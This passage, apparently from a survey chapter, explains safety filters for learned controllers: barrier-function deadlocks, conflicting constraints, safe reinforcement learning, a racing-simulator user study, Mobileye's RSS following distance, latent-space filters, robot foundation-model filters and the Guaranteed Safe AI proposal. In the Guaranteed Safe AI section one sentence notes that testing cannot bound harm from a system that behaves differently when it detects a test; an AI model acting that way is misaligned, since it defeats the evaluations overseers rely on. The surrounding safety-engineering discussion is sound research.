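The other difficulty is false alarms. The shield in the highway study was designed to check whether traffic was behaving as the model predicted and to work only while it was. In early experiments, the simulator deviated from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state was still inside the safe set, and they had to loosen even that check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

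Field data could show whether explicit assumptions protect against accidents in practice. A fleet operator would have to record how often each assumption failed, whether the monitor detected the failure, and whether the fallback could still have worked at that moment, along with false alarms and total hours driven. Explicit assumptions would be a real protection if most failures triggered a warning in time, but the proofs would have given false confidence if most accidents happened without a warning or after one that came too late. To show with 95 per cent confidence that undetected failures occur less than once in 10,000 hours, an operator would need about 30,000 hours without one, and an independent way of finding failures that the monitor missed.

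## What the safety constraint costs in performance

A margin for weak brakes makes the car slow down earlier on every journey, even when the brakes work perfectly. Researchers disagree about how much a safety constraint reduces performance beyond the effect of such margins. Some argue that a safety filter affects performance little, because it leaves safe commands alone and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that safety and performance do not inherently conflict. Others argue that small corrections can add up to a very different motion. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filtered system can stop short of its goal, circle forever or drift away without limit, even if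 its controller would always have reached the goal without the filter.

Experiments described earlier support both views. The filter for vision-language-action policies barely changed overall task success, while two of the three filters in Kim and colleagues' corridor test kept the robot from ever reaching its goal.

### A robot stuck behind a disc

Suppose a robot moves on a plane with dx/dt = u, so the command u is its velocity. The nominal controller u = −x takes it straight to the origin from any starting point. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0), and the barrier function h is the squared distance from the robot to the disc's centre, minus 1.

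At (3, 0) the robot touches the far side of the disc, and h is zero. The nominal command is (−3, 0), which points straight into the disc. The gradient of h is (2, 0), so the filter allows only commands whose first component is zero or positive. The nearest of these to (−3, 0) is (0, 0), so the robot stops. Its state no longer changes, so the filter gives the same command at every later time step, and the robot stays three units from its goal. Researchers call such a point an undesired equilibrium, or a deadlock.

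In this example the deadlock is easy to escape. If the robot is slightly off the axis, the nominal command has a small component along the edge of the disc. The filter does not change this component, so the robot slides round the disc, slowly at first. If it starts a thousandth of a unit off the axis, it takes about 4 seconds to reach the point where its path to the origin is clear.

With a different nominal controller, the same point attracts the robot from nearby. The controller u = (−x₁, −4x₂) corrects sideways errors four times as strongly, and without the disc it also brings the robot to the origin from anywhere. Near (3, 0), however, a small sideways displacement y now changes at the rate 3y − 4y = −y, so it shrinks. The 3y comes from the filter, whose correction points away from the disc's centre, and the −4y comes from the nominal controller, which pulls the robot back to the axis.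 A robot on the edge of the disc slides back into the deadlock from anywhere within about 48 degrees of (3, 0).

### Tuning the controller and the filter together

In the same example, whether the deadlock attracts the robot depends on the filter's settings. If the designer makes the filter count a sideways change half as heavily as a forward one, the filter's sideways push doubles. The displacement then changes at the rate 6y − 4y = 2y, so it grows and the deadlock no longer attracts the robot.

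Chen and colleagues automate this kind of adjustment. Their program simultaneously tunes the constant α in the barrier condition, the filter's weights and the gains of a linear nominal controller. It simulates the filtered robot from 512 random starting points, measures how far the robot is from its goal during and at the end of each run, and changes the settings to reduce that distance. The method also keeps the nominal controller stable at every tuning step.

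In a simulation with one round obstacle, the stable deadlock disappeared after tuning and every robot reached the goal. With five elliptical obstacles inside a walled area, there were three stable deadlocks before tuning. Afterwards, only unstable ones remained, and all sampled runs reached the goal.

For a single disc, a linear nominal controller with such a filter can do no better than one unstable deadlock. A robot that starts to either side of the axis passes the disc on that side. Because the filtered command varies continuously with position, there must be some starting points in between from which the robot passes on neither side. A planner that picks a side and stores its choice can avoid this, since its command no longer depends on position alone.

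To keep the simulations fast, Chen and colleagues merged all the constraints into one smooth function. The function never exceeds the smallest individual margin, so it is safe, but it can fall below that margin by up to ln(M)/β, where M is the number of constraints and β is a setting. With nine constraints and β = 5, the difference can reach 0.44, which may rule out a narrow gap the robot could have used. The researchers tested only point robots with linear controllers and left nonlinear ones, such as neural networks, to future work.

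### Where tuning cannot help

Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, study linear plants whose constraint has a flat boundary, so there is no obstacle to go round. The filtered plant switches between two sets of linear equations, one for when the filter is inactive and one for when it is active. Its behaviour depends largely on the eigenvalues of the matrix in the second set, which describe how fast different patterns of motion grow or shrink:

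- If any eigenvalue is real and positive, some trajectories grow without limit.
- If the number of positive real eigenvalues is odd and none is zero, there is an undesired equilibrium.
- If all eigenvalues have negative real parts, and the two sets of equations satisfy a further compatibility condition, every trajectory converges to the goal exponentially fast.

For plants with several inputs, the designer can search for a suitable nominal controller by solving a convex optimisation problem. For a simulated mid-size aircraft with its roll rate limited to 0.4 radians per second, a standard optimal controller already satisfied the conditions for convergence. But with only one input, neither the nominal gain nor the filter's settings affect whether there are positive real eigenvalues.

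A safety filter can prevent a controller from stabilizing a system that it would otherwise stabilize. Suppose a tank of chemicals heats itself, and let z be its temperature above the target and c the extra cooling, in suitable units. The temperature follows dz/dt = z − c, and the controller adjusts the cooling through dc/dt = u. Without a filter, the controller u = 4z − 3c brings both variables to zero. Now suppose a filter has to keep c at or below 1 to protect the pipes. At z = 1 and c = 1, the controller commands more cooling, but the filter blocks it and the temperature stays where it is. At z = 1.5 and c = 1, the filter again blocks more cooling, and the temperature rises at an increasing rate.

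The filter enforces its constraint the whole time, but the constraint prevents the cooling that the plant needs. No other controller could cool the tank from that state without violating the constraint. To prevent the failure, the designer would have to constrain the temperature as well, so that the filter acts while enough cooling is still available.

### When no command is left

The results for linear plants assume unlimited inputs, so some command always satisfies the barrier inequality. With real actuators or several constraints, there may be no such command. For example, when the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 60 metres from the wall, a barrier filter with α = 0.5 requires it to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If a lorry close behind limits its braking to 2 m/s², no command satisfies both constraints. The quadratic program then has no solution, but the software still has to send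 a command.

Designers usually relax the performance goal first, as Ames and colleagues did in their cruise control programs. This reduces only performance, but it does not help the car, because both of the car's constraints concern safety.

If the designer relaxes the barrier inequalities as well, the car might brake at 2.25 m/s², halfway between the two limits. Its margin h, currently 20 metres, then falls at 11 m/s instead of the permitted 10 m/s. The car is still in the safe set, but the invariance theorem no longer applies, and the car will leave the set if the conflict continues until h reaches zero.

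*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* gives a program in which the optimiser chooses the coefficient α at each step. With α = 0.6, the car may brake at 2 m/s², which satisfies both constraints. On the boundary of the safe set, h is zero and α makes no difference, so the safety condition there stays strict. The car gives up some of its early, gentle braking. If the lorry never drops back, the conflict returns about 33 metres further on, and the car has to brake fully there.

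A safe set that accounts for the wall, the lorry and the brakes together avoids the contradiction. It is smaller, however, so the car would have had to give up some performance earlier in the journey by slowing down before the lorry came so close.

### Learning with a filter in place

A network that trains with the filter switched on can adapt to the corrections. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways of handling unsafe commands. Suppose the only safe commands are to brake the car at between 2.5 and 5 m/s², but the network outputs a command to accelerate. Action replacement substitutes a safe command that need not resemble the network's, such as full braking or a random command from the safe range. Action projection substitutes the nearest safe command, braking at 2.5 m/s². Action masking lets the network choose only from the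 safe range.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor stabilising itself in two dimensions. All the methods kept the plants safe. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, although comparatively simple to build. Performance improved further when the network lost some reward each time the safety check intervened. In both tasks, the network earns reward for keeping the plant near a resting point, which also tends to keep it safe. The ranking may differ for tasks such as racing, where the highest rewards lie close to the safety limits.

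The penalty gives the network information it would otherwise lack. Without it, projection turns proposals to accelerate, to coast or to brake at 2 m/s² into braking at 2.5 m/s², so all three earn the same reward and training doesn't favor the one closest to safe. This helps explain why, in the CBF-RL experiments, policies trained with the filter alone did markedly worse once it was turned off. But the penalty also changes the task, because the network may avoid states near the boundary even when the best route passes through them.

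### A proof that the filter need not cost anything

Oh and colleagues prove that a network can learn the best safe behaviour without any information about the filter, if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter passes every command that keeps the plant in its largest safe set and replaces every other command with one that does. The filter counts as part of the environment, so the network learns from the rewards the corrected commands bring.

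The best reward achievable with the filter equals that of the best safe controller. The network can do anything a safe controller can do, because the filter passes safe commands unchanged, and it cannot do better than the best safe controller, because only safe commands reach the plant. If training comes within a small amount ε of the best reward in the filtered environment, the network and filter together come within ε of the best safe controller's reward. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place.

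The theorem also assumes that training starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the plant nor the rewards change over time. It assumes the same filter stays on after training, so it does not show that a network that has come to depend on the filter would work without it.

A typical barrier filter is not perfect in this sense, because it makes the car brake earlier than necessary. For such a filter, the same reasoning shows only that the network can learn the best behaviour the filter allows. The theorem compares the network with the best safe controller, so it does not measure what the plant loses by giving up a profitable but dangerous shortcut. It also does not cover how long training takes.

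The theorem is consistent with the results on deadlocks. A network trained with the filter earns little reward by standing at (3, 0), so it can learn to command a sideways velocity, which the filter would pass. The best controller steers this robot round the disc one way from above the axis and the other way from below, with an abrupt switch in between. The theorem allows such jumps, but the argument that a deadlock must remain applies only to commands that vary continuously.

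Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In one task, the car had to reach a goal among four pillars inside a walled square. In the other, it had to drive round a circle as fast as possible without crossing the walls. One filter used a learned estimate of the safety margin. The other, like a Simplex system, simulated a learned fallback manoeuvre that had to end in a safe stop.

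The simulating filter had no safety violations in five training runs per task. The filter with the learned margin had some, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter, one of which ended each attempt after a violation. On the first task, both filters matched the final reward of the method that ended attempts this way. On the second, the simulating filter trained faster and reached a clearly higher reward than any other method, probably because it spent less time on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

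Neither filter was perfect, so the theorem does not apply to these experiments. Their results suggest that an approximate filter can leave performance unchanged, or even improve it, when the car can always stop. Avoiding all violations also requires forecasts that match the plant, which are much easier to obtain for a simulated car than for a real one.

### Human drivers on a virtual racetrack

Human drivers can report what a correction feels like. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 people drove a BMW racing car round the Silverstone circuit in a realistic simulator and tried to overtake a slower opponent. Each person drove unaided for five minutes, then for ten minutes with a smooth filter (29 people), a last-resort filter (29) or no filter (25), then unaided for another five. All of them knew only that they might receive assistance, so the study could account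 for the effect of expecting it.

Both filters used the same neural network, which estimated the smallest future distance to the track's edge or the other car. The network took 133 numbers as input and trained in the simulator for over three weeks without any equations of motion. The last-resort filter, a least restrictive filter, handed control to a learned fallback when the estimated distance reached zero. The smooth filter, a barrier filter, was set to keep the estimated distance from falling by more than 30 per cent in one time step.

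Because the estimate was not exact, the smooth filter was not safe enough when it searched all possible commands. The researchers therefore limited the search to 2,000 candidates between the driver's command and the fallback's.

Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures. They had significantly fewer failures overall than unassisted drivers and left the track significantly less often, but the difference in collisions was not significant. No difference in failures between the two filters was significant.

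A filter that intervenes as rarely as possible can feel more intrusive than one that makes frequent small corrections. The smooth filter intervened for 30.3 per cent of the driving time and the last-resort filter for 19.7 per cent, but the smooth filter changed the driver's command less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305 on the scale used for the controls). Drivers with the smooth filter also reported a significantly stronger sense of control. In the last-resort group, the sense of control fell from the first session to the second.

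Unassisted drivers gave the highest ratings for control. Their ratings were not significantly higher than the smooth-filter group's, but with fewer than 30 people per group, the study could have been too small to detect a modest difference.

The filters did not noticeably slow the drivers down. In the second session, only the smooth-filter group averaged a final lap under three minutes, though the differences between groups were not significant. In the third session, without help, both filter groups' average lap times rose again, while the unassisted group kept improving. This difference was not significant either, but Oh and colleagues suggest that drivers who had used a filter may have relied on it and learned less about driving the car themselves.

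## Whether the specification covers what can go wrong

A controller can fully obey its specification and still cause harm that the specification leaves out, as when the braking car stops short of the wall and the lorry behind runs into it. Researchers disagree about how serious this gap is. Physics gives exact conditions for a collision, an overheated motor or a generator that loses synchrony with its grid, and engineers can prevent these conditions without understanding the network. Many other harms depend on what an object is, what people will do next and whether the sensors register either. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that hand-made descriptions of the state and rigid models of human behaviour have limited control theory so far. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and it tells the child to take a bowl. The advice is harmless until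 the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave, and nobody can write a rule for every such case in advance.

An image can show a cup's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. A robot told to wash the cup can also carry out every motion correctly and still leave it dirty, so the specification needs a separate, measurable criterion for cleanliness.

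### A following distance that depends on another driver

Even a rule as simple as a safe following distance includes assumptions about other people. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such a rule at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. They concede that no car can rule out every accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on all sides, cannot stop one of them from steering into it. It could avoid all such situations only by staying parked.

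Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another one.

The first rule determines the following distance. Suppose the front car, at speed v_f, brakes at its greatest deceleration b_max. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a in that time. It covers at most v_rρ + aρ²/2 metres and reaches at most v_r + ρa. It then brakes at b_min or harder and needs at most another (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) metres to stop. The front car stops after v_f²/(2b_max) metres.

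The front car brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal, the gap only shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The rear car avoids a collision if the initial gap is larger than

d = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or larger than zero if this expression is negative. The table works it out for two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

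| Part of the formula | Distance | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 10.25 metres | The rear car's own conduct, which its designer can test and limit |
| Rear car's braking from 21 m/s | 55.13 metres | Brakes, tyres and road, and a commitment to brake this hard |
| Front car's braking, subtracted | 25 metres | An assumption about how another driver will brake |
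| Required gap | About 40.4 metres | All of these |

The formula and the relation between speed and stopping distance in each row come from physics, but the value of b_max is an assumption about how hard the front car will brake. The front car may be able to brake harder than 8 m/s², and the rear car cannot detect this in advance. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops 5 metres earlier, and the rear car hits it at about 6.3 m/s despite having followed the rule.

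If a designer assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the required gap would be 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that such defensive driving would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the assumed values, because these determine what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

### Responsibility and harm

When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If every road user follows the rules and the assumptions hold, there are no accidents. The proof is by induction over the periods in which the gap is too small, much like the argument for a Simplex system.

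The car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit on its acceleration, but only because the rules never require a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that would make the front car accelerate when someone approaches fast from behind. That rule could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead, and the software would then have to consider all the vehicles together.

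Under RSS, the driver of the lorry behind the braking car is responsible for keeping a safe distance. If the driver fails to and the lorry hits the car, the car has met its specification even though the people in it are hurt. The fifth rule partly addresses this by requiring the car to avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another.

Formal verification can prove that the rules work as intended. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives safety theorems for two cars in one lane that drive in the same direction or towards each other. In the second case, both cars have to brake. With the values above and both braking at 4 m/s², they would need about 131 metres between them. The theorems establish whether the distances are sufficient under the assumptions, but not whether real drivers satisfy those assumptions.

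A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions and behaviour that engineers design it to handle. For aircraft collision avoidance, this domain includes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. According to Bajcsy and Fisac, engineers without good models of people have usually assumed the worst, which makes machines too cautious in ordinary encounters. Models trained on human behaviour could narrow the range of actions a machine has to guard against, but nobody yet knows how pessimistic such a model should be.

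### Constraints stated in words

A kitchen robot may have to avoid the wine bottle today and the milk carton tomorrow. Several groups let users state such constraints as needed. The robot navigation system in *From Words to Safety* (2025) uses a language model to fit free-form instructions into predefined templates, and a safety filter enforces the resulting constraints. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies an image of the situation to avoid.

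Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter to follow many instructions, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". Its input is the internal representation that a robot foundation model computes from camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. A learned function uses this representation to estimate the smallest future margin, as in reachability analysis. If the estimate for the robot's next action is too low, the filter samples alternatives and picks the passing one closest to the original action.

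The filter was tested on three simulated tasks, with 50 scenes each. In the first, the robot moved a block to a goal. In the second, it wiped dirt off a tabletop, and in the third, it stacked coloured blocks in a prescribed order. A second version of the filter received the exact positions of all objects instead of images. The table covers the first two tasks, in which the instruction named objects to avoid.

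| Task | Filter | Runs with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | None | 76% | 100% |
| Moving a block | Exact positions | 46% | 60% |
| Moving a block | Camera images | 46% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | None | 84% | 62% |
| Wiping a table | Exact positions | 48% | 8.6% |
| Wiping a table | Camera images | 72% | 6.4% |

The filter did respond to the words. In a separate test of the block-moving task, the robot headed for the named object and an unnamed one in turn. It touched the named object in 26 per cent of runs and the unnamed one in 74 per cent. With objects new to the filter, these figures were 52 and 60 per cent, so the difference nearly disappeared.

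In the block-moving task, there were no fewer collisions when the filter received exact positions than when it received camera images, so poor vision explains only part of the failures. The filter's learned estimate of the future was evidently unreliable even with perfect input.

The words only selected which object to avoid, and the simulator still defined harm as coming within a fixed distance of it. Tabbara and colleagues had considered letting a vision-language model judge from an image whether a failure had occurred, which could also cover spills and unstable stacks. They tested eleven models on 250 images of failures and 250 without. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4 per cent of the failures. Several others classified almost every image as safe. One model recognised 85.6 per cent of the failures but wrongly flagged nearly two thirds of the safe images. The researchers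 concluded that these models could not yet define what a filter should prevent.

### Safe sets in a learned latent space

No one can easily write down equations for sweets sliding out of an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the equations with a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene changes after an action. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and the world model predicts the next z. People label images as failures or not, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to be negative for failures. The safe set then comes from the same kind of equation as in reachability analysis:

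V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }.

V(z) is negative if a failure has happened or if the world model predicts that no action can prevent one. Reinforcement learning approximates V because the latent state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many to compute V exactly.

In one simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a minimum distance would have been the wrong constraint. In an example run, V became negative 14 steps before the blocks had fallen over. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the proportion with a fallen block from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the proportion of safe successes from 64 to 80 per cent.

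The researchers then had a real robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded attempts, 1,000 of which were random movements. To get a controller that would often spill, they trained it on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag. With the filter, this controller spilled sweets in 26.4 per cent of 15 runs, 63.6 per cent fewer spills than without it, or about 4 runs instead of 11. With so few runs, the true failure rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere between about 8 and 55 per cent. The spills were also smaller, and all but one lost less than 5 per cent of the bag.

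Nakamura and colleagues state that even an exact solution for V would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they left right turns out of the training data for a simulated car, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Treating unsafe states as safe is the more dangerous error. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes world models that predict harmless outcomes in situations that their training data covers poorly, so the filter misses even familiar kinds of failure.

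### What the encoder leaves out

If the encoder gives a sealed bag and an open one the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. Lifting the bag by its closed end is safe if the bag is sealed but spills the sweets if it is open, so the filter must either allow some spills or block some harmless lifts.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this loss by sorting recorded actions into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. For example, if 200 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe action, the overlap is 20 per cent. A filter that gives one answer per cell must reject those 200 safe actions to reject every recorded unsafe one. A filter that reads the exact latent state can do better within a cell, but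 it still cannot separate two situations with identical latent states.

Mootz and colleagues also set the filter's threshold by conformal prediction, which earlier studies used to bound model error. With at least 19 recorded unsafe actions not used in training, they can choose a threshold that gives the filter at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a new unsafe action. This bound holds for any encoder, although a poor one makes the filter refuse more safe actions. It requires new unsafe actions to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The 5 per cent limit applies to each unsafe proposal separately, so if a robot's controller made 20 independent unsafe proposals, the chance that the filter accepted at least one could be as high as 64 per cent.

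Researchers compared three ways to use the safety labels in a visual navigation task: in a classifier added to a finished world model, in training the world model itself, and in a separate encoder. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. The encoder can preserve details that the world model discards, but it cannot recover anything the camera did not record.

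### Filters on robot foundation models

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions commonly combine a vision-language model with a conventional barrier filter. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AEGIS, in which a vision-language model names the most dangerous obstacle in the scene. A detector finds the obstacle in the image, depth cameras locate it in space, and the program fits an ellipsoid around it. The barrier filter then keeps an ellipsoid around the robot's hand away from the obstacle's ellipsoid.

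The theorem guarantees that the hand never touches the obstacle if the model names the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the hand. In 1,600 simulated episodes, the share without a collision rose from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent, so almost a third still had one. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the robot no longer knocked objects into its own path.

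Hu, Liu and colleagues blame the remaining collisions mainly on wrong names, wrong positions and obstacles that the program made too small. The theorem requires the fitted ellipsoid to enclose the whole object, but it may not, because the program's clean-up step discards the 20 per cent of measured points furthest from the centre. The filter also left the rest of the arm unprotected.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* extends this design to the wrist and forearm and tracks the obstacle as it moves. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave the same plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected the wrong object. Such a filter can satisfy its inequality while the robot knocks over a glass it should have avoided.

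Better perception would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions. In the test where the obstacle moved furthest in one direction, the complete system had a collision in 22.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 18.4 per cent when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The elbow and upper arm were still unprotected, and the filter only approximated how the other parts of the arm would move. If no command satisfied all the constraints, the filter let the original command through.

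The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The collision rates given earlier for this filter include every episode in which the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre. If only episodes in which the robot touched the obstacle count as collisions, the rates fall to 53.9 per cent without the filter and 13.2 per cent with it. A real arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. It completed its task in 13 runs without the filter and 11 with it.

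Sometimes the specification conflicts with the task. In simulations for *VLPSA* (2026), which protects the robot's whole body, the controller sometimes tried to pick up an object that the filter did not allow it to touch. The filter enforced its constraint, so the robot failed the task. Whether that was the right outcome depends on what the user wanted.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose proofs of safety for AI systems in general. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the braking car, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is the constraint d ≥ 0, and the proof is the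 stopping-distance argument.

The proposal is most persuasive in how it divides the work. Finding a controller and a proof may take a powerful AI system that nobody trusts, but a small, simple program can check the proof. People then only have to examine the world model and the specification, which experts can read and criticise, unlike a network's weights. The world model can include uncertainty, so the proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm. Testing cannot give such a limit for situations the tests do not represent, or for a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

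Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model and never directly to the physical world. He argues that the most feared harms from AI, such as an engineered pathogen, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model well enough. He adds that even with a good model, engineers would need precise measurements of the starting conditions and would have to keep inspecting the real system to check that it still matched the proof.

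The proposal already contains part of a reply to Dickson. A world model does not have to predict everything, because it can allow for a wide range of outcomes, as a bound on braking force does. Engineers also rely on imperfect models for bridges and aircraft. This reply works well where a few measurable quantities determine the harm, but less well for a harm that nobody can yet define. Allowing for a wide range of outcomes does not help if the specification cannot distinguish the harmful ones, as Tabbara and colleagues found with spills and unstable stacks.

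The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced £59 million for a programme based on this idea, Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to produce solutions with proofs, and test them in areas such as energy networks. Energy networks suit the method because much of the model is already known from physics and operators already have limits on voltage and frequency.

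### What certification standards ask for

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a car with no hardware or software fault could still crash because of a bad decision, and that no standard covered such decisions. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, deals with faults. ISO 21448, published in 2022, added hazards that arise without any fault, including those from an incomplete specification. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that their data suit those requirements, and present a structured safety argument.

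In aviation, ASTM F3269 describes how to use run-time assurance for a function too complex for conventional certification. The monitor enforces only the limits that engineers have specified.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) looks more closely at the learned component. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Applicants must define the operational design domain, show that the training and test data represent it, and provide evidence that the model performs well on new data from that domain.

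All of these standards leave it to the developer to identify the hazards. An assessor can question the developer's list, but none of the standards includes a test that would prove it complete.
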